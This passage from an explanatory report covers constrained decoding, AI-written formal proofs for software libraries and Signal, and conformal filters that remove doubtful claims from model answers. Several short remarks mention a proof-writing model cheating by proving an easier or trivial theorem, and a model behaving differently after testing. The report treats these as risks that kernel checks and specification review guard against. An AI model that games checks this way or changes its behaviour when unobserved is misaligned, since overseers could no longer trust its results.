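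Three newer commercial models did almost as well when asked for a format as without one, and some did better. But when masking enforced an XML grammar, one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 59 points lower in mathematics. When masking enforced JSON, it scored about the same as with no format, so developers can't assume that a result for one format holds for another.

On the other side, Geng and colleagues found small improvements. Llama 3.1 8B solved 80.1% of a set of school mathematics problems without constraints and between 81.6% and 83.8% with the four open engines. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, compared constrained and unconstrained generation with the same prompt and the same required format, and masking matched or improved the results. They also prove that this is no accident. If $Z_i$ is the share of probability that the mask leaves at step $i$ on the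 way to a valid answer $y$, then

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge p(y),$$

because no $Z_i$ is larger than 1. In the two-digit example, masking raises 00 from 0.09 to 0.90 and leaves 11 at 0.10. So masking never makes a valid answer less likely than it was in a single unconstrained attempt, even though 11 would do much better with retries.

The theorem assumes that the model's reasoning is fixed and counts a right answer in the wrong format as a failure. Lee and colleagues tried to extract the answer even when the format was broken, which probably explains part of the disagreement. The insurer's software can't use an answer it can't read, so Nguyen and colleagues' way of counting is fairer in that case. Their largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that also contained information about the answer. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names,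 the engine allowed only answers of exactly four letters.

Both sides agree that the model should reason before the constraint takes effect. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does this within a single response, achieving 100% valid formats with 5 to 20 extra tokens. Anthropic likewise leaves the model's thinking unconstrained and applies the grammar only to the final response. The order of fields can matter too. Anthropic's engine puts mandatory fields before optional ones, so a schema with a mandatory answer and an optional explanation makes the model answer before explaining.

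### Valid JSON, wrong date

OpenAI's documentation warns that a model will try to follow the schema even when the input has nothing to do with it, so it may make up content. If a clerk scans a blank form by mistake, the model has to invent a date unless it refuses or runs out of tokens, because the insurer's schema doesn't permit an empty value. The insurer can change the schema to permit one, but the mask can't ensure that the model chooses it when the date is missing. A grammar of this kind also can't establish that a well-formed reply obeys a written policy.

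*The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the more worrying outcome "wrong answer, valid schema". For the letter with the smudged year, 1987 and 1981 both have the right form, so the engine allows either. The model may return `{"date":"1981-03-03"}`, which is valid JSON with exactly the required field and a real calendar date, but the date is six years too early.

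## Turning tests into proofs: compiled code from 123 software libraries

A grammar engine controls only the form of an output. When the output is a computer program, it is sometimes possible to prove how the program will behave on every input it could receive. Such proofs used to take experts years, even for small programs. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed that a language model can now write them in bulk. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. (A library is ready-made code that other programs use, for example to read an image or unpack a file.)

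### From fuzz test to theorem

The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes. The programmer writes a short function, called an entry point, that passes each input to the library, and doesn't need to specify expected answers. This function is also called a fuzz harness, but it is unrelated to software that tests language models. The fuzzing tool generates the inputs, usually by altering earlier ones and keeping those that reach new parts of the code. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzz tests continuously for many open-source projects.

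A fuzz test that finds no crash gives an empirical result about the inputs it tried. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a theorem about all of them:

$$\text{for every input } d \text{ smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program run on } d \text{ exits normally.}$$

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit means no crashes, memory-safety errors or failed assertions. A memory-safety error is the use of memory outside the area reserved for the purpose, which attackers can often exploit to take over a program. An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if a condition is false.

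The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try them all. An invented example shows how a proof can cover them anyway. This function reads a note from a file whose first eight bytes give the note's length:

```c
void read_note(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size < 8) return;
    uint64_t n = read_length(data);   // length claimed by the file
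    char *note = malloc(n + 1);       // reserve n characters + end marker
    if (note == NULL) return;         // not enough memory: give up
    note[n] = 0;                      // write the end marker
    /* ... copy the n characters ... */
}
```

The computer stores `n` in 64 bits, so the largest possible value is 2⁶⁴ − 1. Adding 1 to that value wraps around to 0. The program then reserves no space and writes the end marker outside the empty block. A tool that tried 10,000 random values of `n` a second would need about 58 million years, on average, to hit this one. Real fuzzers deliberately try extreme values and would probably find it quickly, but they have more trouble when a crash depends on an unlikely combination of several values.

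A prover has to show that every write lands inside the reserved block. For the end marker, this means showing that

$$n < (n+1) \bmod 2^{64}.$$

This is true for every `n` except 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the proof fails only in the faulty case. The programmer can fix the function by adding the line `if (n > size - 8) return;`, which rejects any file whose stated note length is greater than the length of the note it contains. Since the file is smaller than 64 MB, `n` must be too, so the addition can't roll over and the proof succeeds.

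The copying step is a loop that might run millions of times, so the prover uses an invariant, a statement that holds before every round. Here the invariant is that the position `i` is at most `n`. This is true at the start, when `i` is 0. The loop runs another round only if `i` is less than `n`, and then increases `i` by one, so `i` is still at most `n`. Every character is therefore written inside the block, however long the note is.

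### How a small checker can vouch for an untrusted author

Claude wrote its proofs in the language of Rocq, a proof checker. These proofs must spell out every step, and each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of logical rules. The checker's core, called the kernel, only has to confirm that each step applies a rule correctly.

Checking an answer is much easier than finding one. It takes some searching to find two numbers that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. In the same way, a model can try thousands of wrong approaches, and only a proof that passes the kernel counts. Before this work appeared, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

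The author could still cheat by proving a different theorem from the one people wanted, or by adding an assumption that makes the theorem trivial. Software can check for both when the right statement is already known. For Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, another proof checker, in 11 days. A separate tool then confirmed that the statement they proved matched the one in Lean's standard mathematics library and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had to read the 13 million lines. This kind of comparison is harder for theorems about software, because people have rarely agreed on the right statement in advance.

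### What Rice's theorem forbids

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Readers who know this result may object that such proofs are impossible.

The reason is easiest to see for crashes. Suppose a perfect crash detector existed. Given any program P, we could write a new program that simulates P and crashes once P finishes. The new program crashes exactly when P finishes, so we could use the detector to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

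Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program, such as the repaired `read_note`. A prover can also fail on some programs, whereas the perfect detector ruled out by the theorem would have to be right about every one. Claude failed on some of the fuzz tests, and according to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing specifications for these as well. Strictly speaking, the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, while each program in this project had a fixed memory budget. A computer could in principle try every case for such a program, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

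### What Claude proved and what it found

The proofs cover 239 entry points in the 123 libraries, and the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from a Russian technology news site, puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq. A typical compiled program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

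Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, an XML-parsing library, where certain inputs could cause a write past the end of a buffer. Anthropic reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. OSS-Fuzz had been running the existing tests all along, so this is strong evidence that the proofs went beyond those tests. Because Claude repaired the bugs, some of the theorems apply to repaired versions of the libraries and give no protection to someone who still runs an old version.

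For the entry points it covers, a proof of this kind is much stronger than a statistical certificate. A Lumos certificate applies only to prompts from a chosen distribution, while the no-crash theorems don't depend on a distribution. They hold for inputs crafted by an attacker as well as for ordinary files, provided that everything the proof relies on is correct.

### What the proofs rely on

*Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on specifications for AI-driven verification, calls the method OSS-Verify and lists the parts that people have to trust. One is the fuzz test, because it defines correct behaviour. Another is the environment model, a mathematical description of what each machine instruction does and how Linux responds when the program requests something such as more memory. The Rocq checker, the compiler that built it and the computer it runs on must also work correctly. The 600,000 lines of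 proof need essentially no human review.

The proof does not rely on the compiler being correct, because the theorem is about the finished machine code. Compilers have bugs, and a proof about the C code would miss any error that the compiler introduced. Researchers also do not have to describe the C language, whose rules are in some ways more complicated than a processor's. They can use one model of the processor for programs written in any language.

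Each theorem applies only to one particular compiled file. The programs ran on a model of RISC-V, an open processor design with relatively simple instructions. They were single-threaded (they did one thing at a time) and statically linked (the file contained all the library code they needed). Most computers have x86 or ARM processors, and most programs load shared libraries when they start, so a user's copy of libexpat consists of different instructions from the ones in the proof. The formal guarantee doesn't cover that copy, but the proof is still good evidence about it, because most memory errors come from the C code and would appear on any processor.

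*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows that proofs are much harder in the usual setting, an x86 processor with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Even a simple program there runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before its main part begins. A routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the simple library used on RISC-V and 316 in glibc. Leip's team did prove a security property for a complete x86 program, but under a longer list of conditions, including that the processor matches the model in the team's test machine. The theorem also allows the program to crash before its main part begins.

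Errors in the trusted base do occur. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of Rocq to verify xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard model of the RISC-V processor that the proof was supposed to rely on. *Who watches the watchers* describes a fuzz test of a formally verified version of zlib, a compression library. The test found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run, which the proof had not covered. The proofs still have value, since a trusted part that many projects share gets more scrutiny over time, but people should keep testing software after it has been proved correct.

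### What "no crash" leaves out

Crashes are convenient to rule out because they are almost always wrong, whatever the program is for, so nobody had to write a new specification for each of the 123 libraries. But a date library that turns 3 March into 4 March without crashing satisfies the theorem, and so does one that ignores its input and exits immediately.

Some fuzz tests also check that a library's output is correct. A test for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result and fail an assertion if the decompressed output differs from the original. Because a failed assertion counts as a crash, proving that this test never crashes also proves that compression loses no data. This still leaves a specification gap, because a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would pass.

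A fuzz test also calls only some of a library's functions, often with fixed settings, and the theorem doesn't apply to other functions or settings. *Pre-QED* questions whether these tests are a good basis for verification, because people wrote them to provoke crashes, not to describe how other programs will use the library. But the tests already existed, so Claude couldn't make its task easier by choosing a weaker theorem.

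Most software errors have no general criterion of failure, so somebody has to work out what the particular program should do. Anthropic has tried giving that job to an agent too. The agent reads the code of a Python package, infers properties that should always hold, and tests them on many generated inputs. For example, sorting a list twice should give the same result as sorting it once. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used packages for numerical work. But a violated property could also mean that the agent had misunderstood what the code was meant to do, so people had to validate the findings extensively before reporting them to the developers.

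Proving code correct is easier when there is an official standard to check it against. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib data format. Python has no equally precise document. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) points out that, in practice, "Python" means whatever CPython, the standard program for running Python code, does.

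Anthropic's project included an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour. To check whether it behaved like CPython itself, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the several hundred differences were known edge cases. The evidence that the interpreter matches CPython itself therefore comes only from testing, since the proof covers only its match to the description.

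Andrews and Zhang went further in the same direction by having Claude Opus 5.5 agents copy CPython's functions line by line into Lean and test each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. The agents have so far finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and have produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory from ordinary Python code. The theorems are about the Lean copies, not CPython's own code.

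### Signal: a richer specification

A few weeks later, Google DeepMind attempted to prove a more ambitious kind of property. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. A fuzz test can't express these properties, because a program can leak every message without crashing. The researchers had to specify precisely what an attacker can do and what must stay secret.

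They proved four main properties:

- **Handshake secrecy.** An attacker can't learn the secret key that two people agree on when they first make contact.
- **Authentication.** Each person is really communicating with the holder of the other's key.
- **Forward secrecy.** Someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security.** After a theft of keys, the conversation becomes secure again once both sides have exchanged fresh ones.

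An agent first wrote the specification in Lean under human guidance. Teams of other agents then searched for proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, so an agent gained nothing by proving an easier theorem.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, the company's announcement (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the specifications and a model of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set found in most phones. Someone reviewing 500 lines a day could read the trusted part in about ten working weeks, but would need about 50 years to read the proofs.

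Earlier work had proved similar properties of Signal's protocol on paper, or of idealised versions of the code. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to link such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a compiled test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole of libsignal. Proofs about the encryption code also can't protect someone from an attacker who has their phone and is reading the screen.

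This project proved much more than Anthropic's did, but for far less code. The no-crash property is the same for every library, so adding another library requires hardly any new specification. The Signal properties took careful work by people who know cryptography, and a different product would require redoing most of it.

### Have cheap proofs only moved the problem?

Several verification specialists warn that people will read too much into results like these. Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that verifies software for customers. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), they argue that as proofs become easy to produce, the hard part becomes modeling the program and writing the specification. A checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions match the real program or that the theorem expresses what anyone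 wanted.

Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the part of the Etcd database that keeps several computers in agreement. Claude essentially returned the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. Across leading language models, formal models of this kind scored close to 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

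Another example shows how a false claim can get a valid proof. Researchers gave a model the incorrect statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model translated the statement into Lean but made x a natural number, so 3ˣ can only be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, never 5. Since the condition can never be true, any conclusion follows from it, including 3ˣ⁺² = 51. A theorem about software can be empty in the same way if it assumes something that never happens when the program runs.

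Companies that have tried AI-written proofs report similar difficulties. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that writing the trusted definitions was harder than obtaining the proofs, which Claude produced with little help.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, software-testing researcher Alperen Keles (2026) thinks people should drop the phrase "formally verified software" and name the properties they have proved. He writes that readers used to assume researchers hadn't just proved something trivial, because their reputations depended on the work and other experts reviewed it closely and built on it. He estimates that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, which strains these safeguards. He also points out that a bug report is easier to trust than a proof, because anyone can run the reported input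 and see the crash, while a claim about all inputs fails if any trusted part is wrong. Some software, such as a user interface, has no precise notion of correctness.

These objections are right about proofs in which a model writes the program's description, the specification and the proof, and no one reviews the first two. They are weaker against the two large projects, because both worked on the compiled code itself and not on a model's interpretation of it. (Keles agrees that this helps but considers the remaining trusted part huge.) In Anthropic's case, the specifications came from fuzz tests that programmers had been using for years. If a test did nothing, the programmers who wrote it could have noticed how little code it ran. In Google DeepMind's case, people guided the specification before the proofs began.

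Proving a narrow property can also be very useful. Memory errors are among the most common ways for attackers to break into C software. A proof that rules them out for every input under 64 MB removes that class of attack from the code it covers, even if the library still gives some wrong answers. A careful attempt at a proof can also reveal flaws before there is any code to test. In Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, engineers working on a blockchain found a flaw in their rules for account balances while modelling the design in Rocq. They later proved that the finished C++ function matches the model, which closed the gap that Tolmach and Klaus worry about.

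### Proofs about code, not about the model

All these theorems are about finished programs. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points and repaired some of the code behind them, but this doesn't guarantee that its next repair will be correct or that it will find a proof for the next library. The count of 239 leaves out failed attempts, so it isn't a pass rate. Proving something about the behaviour of a whole AI system is a far harder problem.

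A harness can still use proofs to filter a model's outputs. Suppose the insurer asks a model for a program that reads old claim files, and requires a proof that the program never crashes. The harness runs the proof checker on each submission and discards any program without a valid proof. As long as the trusted base is correct, every program that gets through will never crash, however unreliable the model is. But the model may need many attempts, or may never produce a valid proof.

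This works because a program is fixed and exact rules define what each instruction does. The insurer could ask for a proof that the program handles every file without crashing and, with more effort, a proof that it copies each claim amount correctly. If the model instead writes a letter explaining to a customer why the insurer denied a claim, no comparable rules determine what the sentences mean or whether they are true.

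## Filtering free text to a promised error rate: conformal factuality

Conformal factuality, described in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024), removes doubtful statements from a model's answers. If people have marked the errors in enough earlier answers, the method can guarantee that, for example, at most one new answer in ten will still contain an error. The guarantee is statistical, since software can't prove that prose is true. Lumos also gives a statistical guarantee, but it measures how often a model fails, while conformal factuality shortens the model's answers until failures are rare enough.

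### How the filter finds its threshold

The method works as follows:

1. A language model splits each answer into claims, meaning single factual statements.
2. A scoring procedure gives each claim a number for how reliable it seems. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and count how many of them supported the claim.
3. People label every claim in $n$ example answers as true or false.
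4. For each example answer, the software notes the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Deleting everything up to that score would leave only true claims.
5. The software sorts these $n$ scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. Here $\alpha$ is the error rate the user accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up.
6. In each new answer, the software deletes all claims that score at or below the threshold. A language model then joins the remaining ones into readable text.

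With invented scores, an example answer about the physicist Marie Curie might look like this:

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She was a physicist | 0.98 | true |
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.90 | true |
| She won three Nobel Prizes | 0.70 | false |
| She died in 1934 | 0.65 | true |

This answer gets a score of 0.70, because removing its false claim (she won two prizes) means deleting every claim scored 0.70 or lower. That also deletes the correct year of her death. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible score, because it needs no deletions.

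With 99 labelled answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.82, the filter keeps only claims that score above 0.82. The guarantee for a new answer is

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With eight labelled answers, the rank would be 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth score, so the filter would have to delete everything. A promise of 90% therefore needs at least 9 labelled answers, and 99% needs at least 99.

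### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If someone shuffled the 99 labelled answers together with the new one, nothing about them would suggest which was new. Independent random draws from the same source meet this condition.

Each of the 100 answers has a highest-scoring false claim, though we don't yet know which claim that is in the new answer. If we rank the answers by this score, the new one is equally likely to land in any position, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case, its highest-scoring false claim scores no higher than the threshold, which is the 90th smallest of the 99 old scores, so the filter deletes that claim and every other false one in the answer.

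The guarantee would hold even if the software scored claims at random, but the filter would then delete far more true claims to remove the false ones.

The reasoning comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book. The method usually produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a multiple-choice question, the set might contain every option that the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. Free text has too many possible answers to list, but Mohri and Hashimoto noticed that a vague statement represents a set of answers. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers every more specific answer that places his birth there, including the correct one, Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville. Deleting details makes an answer vaguer and therefore more likely to cover the truth.

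### What the first filter removed

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, using 50 questions from each of three collections. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies.

GPT-4 did worst on short biographies, often of obscure people, and only about a quarter of the biographies were free of false claims. The filter raised this share to about 80% but removed around half of all claims. On questions people had typed into Google, the filter raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points, from over 75%, and removed about a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing only about a tenth of the claims.

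The filter removed a wrong date of birth and a claim about award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept the statements about his career and books. It removed everything from a biography of a Colombian high jumper. The system replied that it was "uncertain about the specific details" and recommended a search engine.

These figures describe an old model. A model that makes fewer errors needs a less strict filter and loses less text.

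### An average, not a promise about each question

The 90% is an average over questions. Suppose filtered answers are error-free 97.5% of the time for the easy four fifths of questions and 60% of the time for the hard fifth. The average is exactly 90%, so the guarantee holds, but someone who asks only hard questions will get an answer with an error 40% of the time.

A guarantee for each individual question would be better, but *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) cites proofs that an exact one is impossible without further assumptions. Testers can instead ask for a guarantee that holds within groups of questions. The simplest method computes a separate threshold for each group, which requires enough labelled answers in every group. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a more flexible method by Cherian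 and colleagues, who extended Mohri and Hashimoto's filter to provide guarantees across subgroups of prompts.

Ye and colleagues let the threshold vary with measured features of the prompt, such as its estimated difficulty. If one of the features marks medical questions, the guarantee holds for medical questions as a group. It still assumes exchangeability, and it doesn't cover groups the features don't capture. The guarantee is also weaker than Mohri and Hashimoto's, because the system returns several complete answers, at least one of which is correct with the stated probability, and the user has to work out which.

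The guarantee also averages over the choice of labelled examples. An unlucky set of 99 can produce a threshold that is too low, and a company that keeps using it will keep exceeding the promised error rate. If the scores have no ties, the true success rate of a threshold from 99 examples varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. In the original experiments, which used 25 answers to set the threshold and 25 to test it, the measured rate varied by about 9 points, partly because the test sets were small.

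Ye and colleagues offer a variant that aims for an error rate slightly below the target, so that the threshold meets the target with high confidence. This margin shrinks with more labelled prompts, but the proof needs an extra assumption about how smoothly the scores are distributed. A tester can avoid that assumption by labelling a fresh sample of filtered answers and applying the Clopper–Pearson formula to the number that contain errors.

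### When the new cases differ from the old

Exchangeability fails if users start asking about different subjects or the company changes the model. It would also fail if a model behaved differently after testing. Several 2026 studies measured how much damage such changes do.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that give the model a reference text along with each question. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents for the model to use. The tests used 601 biographies, about 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 search questions, with open-weight models of many sizes.

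One test compared thresholds set with 50 examples from the model under test and thresholds set with Mohri and Hashimoto's old examples, which GPT-4 had written. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target for one model, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they did not meet it consistently for other models.

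In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Adding false claims to the labelled examples too restored the promised rate if the share of false claims was at least as large in the examples as in the new answers, but many more answers were then empty. This fix also requires knowing roughly how many such errors to expect.

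#### Changed settings

The guarantee can fail even when the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models under 12 combinations of temperature and numerical precision. Companies often store a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. The tasks had a fixed list of possible answers, so the method returned sets of options rather than filtered text. These sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time.

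The table shows how often this happened at a temperature of 0.5 and the lowest precision, averaged over the models. The columns differ in the settings used to compute the threshold.

| Task | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

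Lowering the temperature can remove the right answer from the set. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.3 at temperature 1, and the method keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. Both options stay in the set. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16, so the method drops the right answer.

Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest repair is to compute a threshold for every combination of settings and use the most cautious one. This brought the rate back to the target in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. It works only if those combinations include the settings the company ends up using. The audit did not test claim filtering, but scores from repeated sampling, like Mohri and Hashimoto's, also depend on the temperature.

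#### Changed company

Other participants in a conversation can have a similar effect. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) computed thresholds for four open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions on their own. They then asked the same questions after a made-up conversation in which other participants all gave the same wrong answer. The share of prediction sets that contained the right answer fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. When the others all gave the right answer, it rose to about 94%.

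With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90% and Qwen2.5-7B fell to 61%. Computing the threshold from answers given under the same pressure restored the 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A defender would also have to know in advance which questions an attacker would target.

#### Reweighting the old examples

If the questions have changed, a tester can give more weight to the old examples that resemble the new ones. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. When they compute the threshold, they give more weight to old questions that the classifier cannot easily separate from new ones.

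The experiments covered 16 models and multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. Each of the 272 ordered pairs of subjects used one subject to set the threshold and the other to test it. With the standard method, every model fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several did so on more than half. Reweighting raised the typical rate for every model, helped most where the standard method had fallen furthest short, and made the sets only modestly larger.

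The method needs a batch of questions from the new subject, though not their answers. Its proven guarantee is also lower than the promised 90%. The shortfall is small if questions with similar meanings have similar scores, but a tester can't measure it without labelled answers from the new subject. Reweighting doesn't help against Hu and Su's attack, because the questions stay the same and only the model's scores change.

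### Who decides what is true

The labels determine what the filter counts as an error, so a 90% guarantee means different things under different labelling rules. Mohri and Hashimoto sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and counted the subjective ones as acceptable. A biography could therefore keep "she was a brilliant teacher" without violating the guarantee. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a stricter rule that accepts only claims the labeller marks as supported and rejects irrelevant or unverifiable ones.

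Researchers increasingly use models to produce the labels. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano and compared a sample of its labels with human ones. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) allows the "oracle" for truth to be a model trained to judge whether one text supports another. The proof then guarantees only agreement with that model. As with any judge model, its mistakes can push the actual error rate above the promised one.

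Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, send or withhold each answer as a whole. Their method needs no labels during use, but it needs a measure of factual error to set the threshold. In their experiments, another program calculated this measure as the difference in meaning between the start of an answer and a set of reference answers. Such a program can rate two sentences as very similar when they differ only in a date. The guarantee limits the measured error, and it assumes that the batches of examples are independent and come from the same source. A more elaborate threshold can't fix such problems, though people can find them by checking the labels.

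### Empty answers count as correct

An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so the guarantee treats it as a success. Without this rule the method couldn't promise anything for questions on which the model knows nothing. But it makes the headline figure easy to misread. If the filter empties 60% of answers and a quarter of the rest contain an error, the success rate is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 90%, as promised. For the answers that a user can actually read, the guarantee implies only

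$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{not empty}) \le \frac{\alpha}{P(\text{not empty})},$$

which here is 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

Chen and colleagues found that empty answers were a serious problem at high targets. They recommend reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, and how often those answers are free of errors. They also propose measuring sufficient correctness, the share of answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the question. To separate the filter's effect from the model's, they also compute it for only the questions whose unfiltered answer was sufficient.

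Better scores would let the filter keep more true claims, but larger scoring models didn't reliably produce better scores. Among the Qwen3 models, one with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion. On biographies, a small model trained to check whether a document supports a claim matched or beat the general-purpose models.

A weaker guarantee also lets the filter keep more text. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for answers about images, limits the average share of false claims instead of the chance that an answer contains any. At a limit of 10%, every answer could contain one false claim out of ten. An empty answer still counts as having no errors.

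Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, keep or discard whole answers instead of cutting them up. Their system writes 20 complete answers to a question and scores each by multiplying the scores of its claims. It discards the answers that score below a threshold, then picks at random from the remaining answers and "I don't know". "I don't know" has a fixed weight of 10%, and the 20 original answers share the other 90% equally. If all 20 pass, the system declines to answer 10% of the time. If five pass, it declines 31% of the time, and if none pass, it always declines.

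The researchers compared this system with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using Llama 3.3 70B. On mathematics problems, the filter left very many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. The new system declined more often as the target rose, but the solutions it gave were complete more often than the filter's. On biographies, the new system's answers were more helpful than filtered ones at high targets, but a judge model preferred the filter's shortened biographies when the comparison included refusals. The new system's answers were also slightly less likely to be free of errors.

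The guarantee assumes exchangeable questions and independent samples from the same model, and a refusal still counts as correct. The system also needs far more labels, because all 20 answers to each example question must be labelled. The biographies required more than 12,000 labelled answers, which GPT-5.4 supplied.

### True, but not what the reader needed

Even a non-empty answer with only true claims can be a bad one. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's mathematics problems asked for the value of $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. GPT-4 got the middle term wrong and answered $3i$. The filter deleted the erroneous step, which left $i + i^{-25} + i$. This expression is correct, but the reader still has to finish the calculation.

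Deleting claims can also break an argument. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that judging claims separately works for biographies but not for reasoning, where each step must follow from earlier ones. A method called coherent factuality keeps a step only together with the steps it depends on. This requires information about the dependencies between steps, which is often unavailable.

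Deleting claims from an answer can make it misleading even if every remaining claim is true. Suppose an answer says that a medicine relieves headaches and that it is dangerous with alcohol. If the warning gets a low score, the filter deletes it and keeps the claim about headaches, which makes the answer more dangerous.

If labellers also reject irrelevant claims, the guarantee covers relevance too. Labelling claims one at a time can't extend the guarantee to completeness, because a missing claim has no label. The filter would also pass claims that are true but harmful, such as instructions for making a poison or a home address that the system should have kept private. The labels in these experiments recorded only whether claims were true or supported, not whether the rules allowed the system to state them.

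## Checking free text against written rules: translation into logic

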